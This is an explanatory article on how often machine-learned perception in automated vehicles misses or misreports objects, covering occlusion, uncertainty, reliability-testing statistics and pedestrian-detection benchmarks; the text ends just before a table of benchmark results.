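# Error rates of machine-learned perception: occlusion, statistical error, and how safety-critical systems allow for them

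## What perception components do and how they go wrong

Machine-learned perception uses statistical models, fitted to labelled examples, to turn sensor data into a description of a machine's surroundings. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems, trains, aircraft and mobile robots all use it to some extent. In each, a *perception component* takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and outputs a list of nearby objects, with the position and motion of each. Other software then uses that list to determine whether to brake, steer or carry on.

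Perception components make mistakes for two reasons. The first is *occlusion*, which means that something blocks the sensors' view of part of the scene, as often happens. The second is statistical error. A model that has learned from examples has some probability of being wrong, even about an object in full view. Both problems persist in the best systems, so the designers of a safety-critical machine need to know how often its perception errs, in what way, and how the rest of the machine responds.

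### From a camera frame to a braking decision

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes most automated vehicles as working in the same three steps, which are to perceive, plan and then act. For example, a car might be driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car in its lane.

The camera sends each frame, a grid of pixels, to a neural network called the *detector*. Kraus and Dietmayer (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection*, give the figures for a common design, YOLOv3. For an image of 1024 by 1920 pixels, the network lays three grids over the image, the coarsest with 32 by 60 cells and the finest with 128 by 240, and proposes three boxes in every cell, for a total of 120,960 candidate boxes. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, a score for whether it contains an object, and scores for the object's class.

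Nearly all of these boxes frame empty road, sky or wall, so the software discards every box whose *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1, falls below a threshold the developers chose. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, so another step removes duplicates. In a crowd, this step can wrongly merge boxes that belong to different people, according to the survey *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020).

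A *tracker* then links the boxes from one frame to the next, predicts where each object will soon be, and keeps track of objects that the detector briefly misses. In a worked example from *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a lidar-based detector runs at ten frames per second, and the tracker drops a car only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames.

*Fusion* combines the camera's results with those of the other sensors, at this point or earlier in the chain. Each sensor makes up for something the others lack. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a camera gives fine detail and is good for telling a cyclist from a pedestrian, but it can only estimate depth from geometry and works less well in glare and bad weather. Lidar measures shape and distance accurately, though fog and rain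 scatter its light. Radar measures distance and relative speed, and darkness hardly affects it, but reflections can make it detect objects that are not there.

The *planner* receives the finished object list. In the case described by Salay and colleagues, the car should stop 4 metres behind a stopped car, braking at a comfortable 2.01 m/s². It must start braking at a distance of v²/2a + 4, where v is speed and a is deceleration, or about 35 metres at 40 km/h. If the stopped car is on the list by then, the planner orders the brakes and there is no collision. If the stopped car drops off the list during braking, the planner treats the road as clear and may accelerate. Salay and colleagues calculate that the shortest gap in the list that makes a crash unavoidable is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. Because the tracker bridges another nine missed frames, it takes at least 14 missed frames to cause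 the collision.

### The kinds of error, and how to count them

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the uncertainties in an object list into existence, classification and state. An existence error is either a *miss* (false negative), where the component does not report a real object, or a *false alarm* (false positive), where it reports an object that does not exist. A classification error is a wrong class, such as a pedestrian listed as a cyclist. A state error is a wrong distance, speed or size.

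The direction of an error often matters more for safety than its kind. Oboril and colleagues group misses with distance and speed errors that make a situation look safer than it is, because either can leave the car without the braking it needs. False alarms, like other errors that make a situation look more dangerous, can cause a hard stop in front of a vehicle following closely. Many errors have neither effect. For example, a phantom object in the neighbouring lane may not change what the car does. Oboril and colleagues call an error *safety-relevant* only if it alters the planner's safety decision, by triggering a needless emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one.

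Two ratios summarise misses and false alarms. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the component reports. *Precision* is the share of reported objects that are real. The invented counts below are for one detector at three confidence thresholds, on a test set with 1,000 pedestrians.

| Threshold | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 950 | 50 | 240 | 95% | 80% |
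| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 50 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 200 | 10 | 80% | 99% |

At a threshold of 0.5, recall is 900 / (900 + 100) and precision is 900 / (900 + 50). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 halves the misses and nearly quintuples the false alarms. The model is the same in all three rows, so a recall figure means little without the precision at the same threshold.

The counts also depend on what testers accept as a match between a reported object and a real one. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) lists the choices. In the tracking test of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, two objects match only if their centres are within 2 metres of each other and their classes agree. Testers who use such a rule count a pedestrian reported as a cyclist as one miss and one false alarm, while others would count it as a correct detection with the wrong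 label. If the detector finds only the rear end of a long truck, the match can also fail because the centres are too far apart, even though the rear end is the part a following car must brake for.

### Hidden, partly hidden and plainly visible objects

A pedestrian can be missing from the object list because a van hides her completely, because the van hides her up to the shoulders, or because the model failed to detect her although she was in full view, and these three causes need largely different remedies.

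When a van completely hides a pedestrian, the sensors receive nothing from her, and better training cannot recover the missing data. What can help is a sensor in another position, a lower speed past the van, or a planner that allows for somebody stepping out. Still, a tracker can carry forward a person who was in view a moment ago, and Hoss points out that radar beams can pass underneath a truck. "Wholly hidden" therefore refers to a particular set of sensors at a particular moment. Hoss leaves testers to decide whether such a person counts as a miss, and suggests that they may leave her out if the planner already assumes a road user behind every obstruction. The nuScenes test counts only objects with at least one lidar or radar point on them, so its miss rate excludes people who returned no points, and a good score is no evidence of how a car copes with them.

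When a van hides only part of a person, the sensors still receive some information about them. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, treat distance and occlusion as limits on the information that reaches the sensors, and list them separately from weaknesses in the model and gaps in its training data. Training on more examples of partly hidden people helps a model recognize a person from a head and shoulders, but it cannot resolve a case where the visible strip of fabric could equally be a coat on a fence.

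A model can also miss a person in full view. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, stress that even the best models err on images drawn from the same source as their training images. Low contrast is one known cause. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, saw missed detections where a pedestrian's outline closely matched the background. Models also err on unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck, people in winter clothes before a detector trained in summer, and a dog on the road, for which a model trained on a well-known set of street scenes has no class. In these cases the sensor data contain the information, so more varied training examples can help, as can a second sensor with different weaknesses or a separate monitor that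 checks the model's output.

Parked cars, walls and moving vehicles can hide people, people in a crowd can hide one another, and a body can hide parts of itself, as when a pedestrian seen from the side shows only one arm. Gilroy and colleagues list all of these, along with people cut off by the edge of the image. They note that datasets had typically overlooked self-occlusion, so many pedestrians labelled "visible" lack features that a detector relies on. *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (2020) cites a figure of about 70% for pedestrians with some occlusion in the Caltech dataset, a collection of American street video. The same review links occlusion by objects to misses, because information is lacking, and occlusion by other people to false alarms, because their bodies add misleading information. But occlusion by other people also causes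 misses, because merging boxes in a crowd loses some of the people.

*Sensor blockage* is a different problem, in which dirt, water, fog or glare spoils the view at the sensor. Some papers call this occlusion too. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), for example, is a set of driving images with artificial dirt, water blur and scratches added. The distinction matters because a parked van hides part of the street only until the car passes it, while mud on the lens covers the same part of every frame. This persistence also makes the mud easier to detect. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) treats soiling detection as a separate recognition task, in which a model estimates where the dirt is and how much it covers. A car that detects dirt on its lens can wash the lens or stop.

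### Uncertainty from the data and uncertainty from limited training

Researchers divide a learned model's uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from properties of the data, such as noise, distance or an ambiguous shape, and more training examples do not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited training, and more examples of the right sort reduce it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports that as the training set grew, the model's epistemic uncertainty fell while its aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. On test images unlike anything in training, epistemic uncertainty rose considerably and aleatoric uncertainty did not.

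An additional measurement can sometimes remove error that more training does not. The thesis *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) illustrates this with two groups of points on a plane that a line can separate perfectly. If the points are projected onto a single axis, the groups overlap, and no rule that uses only that axis can tell the overlapping points apart. Adding the lost dimension back makes the groups separable again. For a vehicle, the extra dimension may come from a lidar next to the camera or a second camera at the other end of the bumper.

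Occlusion plausibly adds to both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The effect on aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, is well supported. Kraus and Dietmayer found that it rose with the occlusion of pedestrians in camera images, and *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports that occlusion also affected it for vehicles in lidar data. The effect on epistemic uncertainty is mainly inferred. Heavily occluded people appear in many different forms, each form is rare in a training set, and models are less certain where examples are few. *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019) supports the last step, since its detector's epistemic uncertainty was higher at distances with little training data. But Kraus and Dietmayer measured epistemic uncertainty against occlusion directly and found no correlation. Their training images may have included enough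 partly hidden pedestrians, or their method, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, may capture this uncertainty poorly. Until it is known which explanation is right, it is safer to treat extra training data as a partial remedy for occlusion than as a complete one.

### Per frame, per object, per episode

Suppose ten pedestrians each stay in view for ten seconds, and two detectors work at ten frames per second. Each detector has 1,000 chances to detect a pedestrian. Detector A misses one pedestrian in all 100 frames and never misses the others. Detector B misses each pedestrian in ten isolated frames.

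Per frame, A and B both miss 10%. Per object, A fails to find one pedestrian in ten, and B finds them all. (If we instead count every pedestrian missed at least once, the rate is one in ten for A and ten in ten for B.) A *miss episode* is an unbroken run of frames in which the same object is missed. A has one episode and B has 100, yet A is far more dangerous. A tracker that tolerates eight missed frames in a row bridges every gap that B leaves, but it cannot track the woman whom A never detects. Similarly, in simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than overall detection frequency did.

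The gap between these numbers would matter less if misses were independent. With an independent miss rate of one frame in twenty, the chance of nine straight misses starting at a given frame is about two in a trillion. Salay and colleagues assume independence in their own calculation, but warn that the assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. A per-frame miss rate doesn't show these runs of misses, and a test that scores only some frames can hide them too. The nuScenes tracking test scores two frames per second, so if a detector running at ten frames per second misses a car for nine frames, almost a full second, the test counts only one or two misses.

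### Why such an error is not a fault

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part or system to fail, such as a broken wire or a programming mistake. When a perception system misses a pedestrian, there is usually no such condition. The camera recorded the light that fell on it, the processor multiplied the numbers correctly, and the network computed the function that its training had produced. The network didn't violate a full specification either, because Hoss and colleagues report from the literature that nobody can fully specify what a perception system should do, apart from its training set. Engineers call such a shortfall a *performance insufficiency*, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers it.

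The same miss can come from a fault or from a performance limitation. Oboril and colleagues contrast a miss caused by a bit flipped by radiation, which is a hardware fault, with one caused by a poorly trained model. For sensors, Possenti and colleagues class defects of hardware, calibration and software as faults in the strict sense, and interference from the environment as a performance limitation. Which precautions work depends on the cause. A second, identical computer guards against the flipped bit but not against the poorly trained model, because two copies of one network make the same mistake on the same image.

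## Theory: where statistical error comes from, and how much testing can prove

Statistical learning theory splits a detector's error rate into three parts: error that would remain under any model, error from the type of model the developers chose, and error from training on a limited number of examples. Adding another sensor reduces the first part, using a bigger network reduces the second, and training on more data reduces the third.

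### Irreducible error, model limits and finite data

*Irreducible error*, or Bayes error, is the error rate of the best possible decision rule, given the data the sensor delivers. Suppose a van hides all but a narrow upright strip of something on the pavement, and that of all the scenes that would produce exactly these pixels, 80% contain a post and 20% contain a person. A detector that must choose one answer makes the fewest errors by always choosing "post", and it is wrong 20% of the time. A detector that instead answered "person" at random in 20% of cases would be wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8).

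For any view, the lowest possible error is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer, and the irreducible error is the average of this minimum over all views. If strips like this one make up 1% of views and every other view is unmistakable, the irreducible error is 0.2%.

A second sensor can lower this figure. Say a thermal camera gives a warm reading for 90% of people and 10% of posts. Of 1,000 strips, 200 are people and 800 are posts, so the warm readings come from 180 people and 80 posts. The best rule is now to answer "person" for warm strips, which gives 80 errors, and "post" for cold ones, which gives 20. The error rate on these strips falls from 20% to 10%.

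*Approximation error* is the gap between the best possible rule and the best rule that the chosen type of model can represent. For example, a detector that processes one frame at a time cannot use the strip's swaying over the last half second, even though the camera recorded it and a different design could use it.

*Estimation error* is the gap between the best model of the chosen type and the one training produced. It shrinks slowly as examples accumulate. If developers pick whichever of M candidate models does best on n independent examples, then with 95% confidence its true error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2√(ln(2M/0.05)/(2n)). With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this bound is 4.6 percentage points, and halving it takes 40,000 examples. Simple bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be useful for neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers,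 but adding examples still brings diminishing returns.

A test score measures only the total error. Developers can look for its sources by checking whether the error falls when they add data or enlarge the model. If neither helps, the remaining error may be irreducible, but it may also come from wrong labels or from new data that is too similar to the old.

### When the likeliest answer is the wrong one to act on

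An accuracy score counts every mistake equally, whereas driving into a person is far worse than braking for a post. Let p be the probability that the strip is a person, C_miss the cost of driving on when it is one, and C_FA the cost of braking when it is not (a false alarm). Assume that correct decisions cost nothing and that braking prevents the harm. Braking then costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, and driving on costs p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to:

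p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the car drives past the strip. Once a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops below 0.2 and the car should brake, even though "post" is still the likelier answer. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

At that setting the car brakes mostly for things that are not people. Among 10,000 objects that each have a probability of 0.002 of being a person, about 20 are people and 9,980 are not. Braking for all of them gives a loss of 9,980 units, while driving past them gives a loss of 20,000, so braking is the right choice even though 99.8% of it is needless. For objects exactly at the threshold, there are 1,000 false alarms per person.

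Few passengers would put up with such a car, and hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision, so the harm it does is not small. Better evidence would help by pushing p towards 0 or 1. The car could also grade its response. If a needless emergency stop does 100 units of harm and a miss does 1,000, the threshold for an emergency stop is 100/1,100, or about 9%. The car could ease off at 0.1% and brake hard at 9%, if easing off early leaves enough room to stop later.

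The rule also requires p to be a real probability, and a detector's confidence score often is not. Measuring a true rate of one in 1,000 to within 20% takes nearly 100,000 labelled boxes. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, even when the scores are not true probabilities.

### What a test without failures proves

When failures are rare, most tests end without one, but a clean test still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the clean result, so this value is called the 95% upper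 confidence limit. If a detector finds all of 1,000 independently chosen pedestrians, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 0.3%.

Showing that a system fails less than once in a million hours takes three million hours without failure, or 342 years for one vehicle that never stops. One failure during the test raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test must run for 4.7 million hours instead. A system that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing three million hours without failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. Developers must therefore build a system much better than the target to have a fair chance of proving that it meets it.

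Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Solving the same equation for n, Kalra and Paddock found that a self-driving fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher, with 95% confidence. A hundred cars, more than any known fleet had at the time, would take 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. With 10,000 cars it would take six weeks, according to Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*

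The requirement grows sharply once the question is how safe the cars are, or whether they are better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figures, all for 95% confidence, are:

| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
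| Measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Show a rate 20% below this, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% requires data on (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect at the human death rate. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles.

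These totals depend heavily on the target and the method. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates 844 million failure-free miles by setting a stricter target, 7.1 failures per billion miles, and doubling the result as a safety factor. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it matters little for the 20% comparison, where Kalra and Paddock expect more than 40 deaths. It matters for large improvements because, by their formula, fewer than three expected deaths would be enough to show that cars are 50% safer, and they recommend the approximation only above 30.

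### Butler and Finelli on ultra-high reliability

Aircraft controls have much stricter targets than any of these. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this target would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. A laboratory testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

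Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered two ways around this. One was to track how fast a program improves as engineers remove its bugs, and extrapolate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and when extrapolated it reached the required level after 23 bugs. But finding the twenty-third bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The method is even weaker for a neural network, because engineers cannot remove its errors one by one. They have to retrain it, which can change its output on any input.

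The other way around this limit is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, which is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at one input per second. If their failures are not independent, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

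Butler and Finelli's central argument is that no feasible test can establish that versions of a program fail independently. They imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. That is several hundred times more often than independence would imply, yet a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. The experiment could detect this only because the programs were fairly unreliable. It is similarly difficult to establish that camera and lidar errors are independent.

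By this argument, testing alone can prove modest reliability targets but not extreme ones. A component that may fail once in 1,000 hours needs only 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful. He shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it can be in every case.

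### Why 100,000 frames are not 100,000 trials

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but in video a detector's misses of the same object tend to come in runs. Survey statisticians have a standard correction. For clips of m frames each, the effective sample size is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in two frames of the same clip. A test set with 1,000 clips of 100 frames has 100,000 frames. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the effective sample is about 1,980. If the detector makes no errors, the naive upper limit on its error rate is 0.003% and the corrected one is about 0.15%, fifty times higher. (The correction was designed for averages, so for a test without errors it is only approximate.)

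Doubling the frame rate to 200 frames per clip raises the effective sample size only from 1,980 to 1,990. Twice as many clips would double it, provided the new clips are independent of the old ones. Clips filmed on the same street on the same rainy afternoon would not be independent.

It is sometimes fair to assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the usual justification: demands on the system are rare, and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. An emergency shutdown system may fit that description, but a camera recording ten frames per second does not. When tests may be correlated, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found cases in which a failure-free record justifies less confidence than a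 record with some failures. A likely reason is that strongly correlated tests, which provide little information, would also produce an unbroken run of successes.

### Distribution shift

A test result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in training or testing and the conditions in use. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. On a test set where 95% of pedestrians appear by day, it misses 1.45% overall. In a taxi fleet that meets 40% of its pedestrians at night, the same detector misses 4.6%.

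If testers have measured the error rate in each condition separately, they can use this kind of arithmetic to correct for a new mix of conditions, but not for a condition the test left out. If a detector was never tested in snow, its miss rate there is unknown, even if the test contained millions of frames.

Shift can also change which answer is best. The 80:20 odds for the strip behind the van depend on how common posts and people are on that pavement. Outside a school at closing time, people might be ten times as common relative to posts. The odds of a person rather than a post would then rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a 71% probability that the strip is a person. A model that learned the old odds would still classify it as a post.

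Software updates cause a related problem, because the updated component is no longer the one that was tested. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier fatality data obsolete.

### Situations nobody has met yet

Even when conditions stay the same, a long test will not include every situation. The *Good–Turing estimate* estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If engineers sort 50,000 unusual encounters into types and find 200 types with only one example, the chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new type is about 200/50,000, or 0.4%.

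The estimate assumes that observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide situations into types. If "animal on the road" is one type, a kangaroo doesn't count as new once any other animal has been seen there. The estimate covers how often new situations occur, but not how dangerous they are.

Philip Koopman (2018) argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* that rare situations come to account for most of the remaining risk, because developers find and fix the common problems first. A very large number of problems may remain, each extremely rare, and fixing them as they appear would then do little to reduce the risk.

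Two cars with the same failure rate can differ in how much safer testing makes them. In this example, each car fails once per million miles. Car A has ten kinds of problem, each causing a failure once per ten million miles. Car B has 10,000 kinds, each causing one per ten billion miles. After ten million test miles, each car has failed about ten times. Car A's developers have seen about six of its ten problems, and fixing them removes some 63% of the risk. Car B's developers have seen ten of its 10,000, and fixing those removes 0.1%. Several of car A's failures are repeats, while almost every failure in car B is of a new kind.

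How closely real driving resembles car B is an empirical question. The argument is strongest if each odd situation needs its own fix, but a general remedy, such as stopping for any solid object whether or not the detector can classify it, would cover many rare cases at once.

### Prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes nothing is known about the car before the road test, but developers have usually inspected the design, run simulations and tested the parts. A Bayesian calculation includes this evidence as a starting probability, called a *prior*, and updates it with the road-test results. But a prior chosen for convenience can be more optimistic than the evidence supports.

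Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for little more than how confident they are, before any road test, that the car meets its engineering goal. In the worked example, the goal is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that confidence. Under this prior, the car in effect either only just meets the goal or is only just worse than a human driver.

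If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the odds in the car's favour are 9:1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19:1. Each mile without a fatal crash raises the odds slightly, because a car as dangerous as a human driver would be more likely to have had one by then. The odds reach 19:1 after 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

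A single death removes most of the advantage. In an example with one fatality and a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the standard calculation requires 243 million miles, while the cautious Bayesian one requires 3.9 billion, even with the 90% prior. Driving more miles without a death also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many miles are driven.

The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, and 90% confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a separate safety system that stops the car when the learned components fail and is simple enough to verify by conventional means. They also concede that justifying such strong priors is still an unsolved problem. The method is more practical for modest targets. For a robot that inspects offshore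 rigs, the goal might be one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim to be proved one in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence that the robot meets the goal, the test requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

### Testing by component

Another approach is to test a system's parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on validating perception, uses a hypothetical target of one dangerous perception error per billion hours. Showing that the whole system meets this target would take about two billion hours of testing.

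The design has three sensors, and an object goes onto the list only if at least two of them report it. If the sensors err independently, they can each make about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours and the system will still meet its target. A test on the order of 1,000 hours can check that rate. If the sensors always err together, each must meet the full target on its own, so the redundancy doesn't help.

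Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar, which work on different physical principles, and believe that much of the saving would survive. But in their own model, if each of the other sensors has a 1% chance of making the same error at the same moment when one sensor errs, the permitted rate per sensor drops to about 3.4 errors in 100 million hours, and an error-free test must last nearly 90 million hours. This is still shorter than a test of the whole system, but much longer than any practical test drive. The saving requires the dependence to be close to zero, which Butler and Finelli showed is very hard to test.

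*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving along a straight road on which stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of obstacles multiplied by the probability of hitting one. Engineers can estimate the two factors separately, making pessimistic assumptions where they have little data, and they do not need to count the obstacles again when they change the detector.

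Suppose, for illustration, that the target is one collision per ten million kilometres and that an obstacle appears every 1,000 kilometres. The car can then hit at most one obstacle in 10,000 and still meet the target. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 approaches to an obstacle without a collision would demonstrate this, instead of 30 million kilometres of driving. This assumes that the test obstacles resemble those on the road, that each approach is independent, and that the estimate of one obstacle per 1,000 kilometres is correct.

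### Accelerated testing

Testers can also stage rare situations more often than they occur on the road. If someone steps out from behind a van on one pass in 10,000, a tester can stage it on every second pass and give each resulting failure a weight of 1/5,000 (1/10,000 divided by 1/2). The weighted average still estimates the failure rate on ordinary roads, but needs far fewer passes. Its accuracy depends on the assumed frequency. If the true frequency is one in 1,000, the estimate for this situation is ten times too low. The method does not solve Koopman's problem, because a situation that nobody thought to stage contributes nothing to the estimate.

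Running tests faster works for systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to reach the first failure, at their target failure rate for aviation, if each test took a tenth of a second. It would take 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, but 1.14 million years for one that receives ten per second, like a flight control computer. A camera-based detector also handles about ten inputs per second. Developers can replay recordings on thousands of computers at once, but replaying the same streets adds no independent scenes, and somebody still has to establish what was in each scene.

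*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares staged tests with ordinary test mileage, using simple models of the probability of failure per scenario, and finds that neither is always better. It also lists basic open questions, including when testers may stop, how much risk is left when they do, and how far a simulator's realism affects the conclusion.

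## Benchmark tests: how often detectors miss partly hidden people and objects

A benchmark is a public set of images with labeled objects and a fixed rule for scoring detectors against those labels. Miss rates for partly hidden people usually come from benchmarks. Detectors generally find most people who are less than half hidden, but miss many more when over half of the person is hidden. Miss rates vary greatly between benchmarks, mainly because each one defines "hidden" and counts misses differently.

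### How annotators measure occlusion

To judge how much of a person is hidden, an annotator has to guess where the hidden part is. In CityPersons, a set of 5,000 street images, annotators draw a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, estimating where either end is if it is hidden. Software turns the line into a full-body box whose width is 0.41 times its height. A second box covers the visible part, and the person's visibility is that box's area divided by the full box's area. For example, a person 100 pixels tall gets a full box 41 pixels wide. If a parked car hides the lowest 40 pixels, the visible box is 41 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall, so the person counts as 40% hidden.

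Because the CityPersons method compares boxes, a lamppost in front of the middle of someone's body hardly changes the visible box, even though it hides a good deal of the body. Gilroy and colleagues therefore proposed adding up the visible body parts, with weights adapted from a rule that doctors use to estimate the area of burns. The head counts for 9% of the body, the torso for 36%, the arms for 18% and the legs for 36%. A pedestrian whose legs are behind a car is 36% hidden by this rule, but about half hidden by the CityPersons method, because legs make up about half of a person's height. On 200 test images, the body-part rule estimated the share of hidden pixels more accurately than the CityPersons method did.

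The datasets also divide the scale at different points:

| Dataset | Partly hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1–35% | 35–80% |
| CityPersons | up to 35% | 35–75% |
| Multispectral Pedestrian | up to 50% | over 50% |
| EuroCity Persons | 40–80% | over 80% |
| KITTI | "partially occluded" | "difficult to see" |

Someone who is 60% hidden is in the heaviest occlusion category in Caltech, CityPersons and the Multispectral dataset, but not in EuroCity Persons. In KITTI, a set of images from German roads, annotators chose a description of the occlusion by eye, without measuring it.

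"Heavy" occlusion can have two meanings even within one dataset. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compares CityPersons results using "heavy" for everyone who is less than 65% visible. This includes people more than 75% hidden, whom the usual CityPersons definition leaves out.

All of these scales apply only to people who are at least partly visible. Annotators cannot mark someone who is entirely behind a van, so these benchmarks, like the nuScenes test, usually leave fully hidden people out of the score.

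### How a benchmark counts a miss

A detector's box rarely matches the labelled box exactly, so benchmarks set a minimum overlap. The usual measure is *intersection over union*, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A detection normally counts only if this ratio is greater than 0.5.

This rule makes it harder for detectors to score well on partly hidden people, because the labelled box covers the whole body and the detector has to estimate the extent of the hidden part. Suppose a car hides the lower 55% of a pedestrian and the detector draws its box tightly around the visible 45%. The overlap is 0.45, so the benchmark records a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector would have reported a person to the planner.

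The number of misses also depends on the confidence threshold. Testers usually report CityPersons results as a *log-average miss rate*, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds. They choose the thresholds so that the detector produces between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. If there were only three thresholds, with miss rates of 40%, 20% and 10%, the result would be the cube root of 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 20%.

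With a camera running at ten frames per second, those settings produce between one false alarm every ten seconds and ten every second. A tracker can discard many false alarms that last a single frame, but a car that braked for even a small fraction of the rest would be unusable. At a threshold strict enough for driving, a detector without a tracker would miss a larger share of people than its log-average miss rate.

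Feifel and colleagues collected the following log-average miss rates for detectors from 2018 to 2022. "Reasonable" means at least 65% visible and at least 50 pixels tall, and "heavy" means less than 65% visible.

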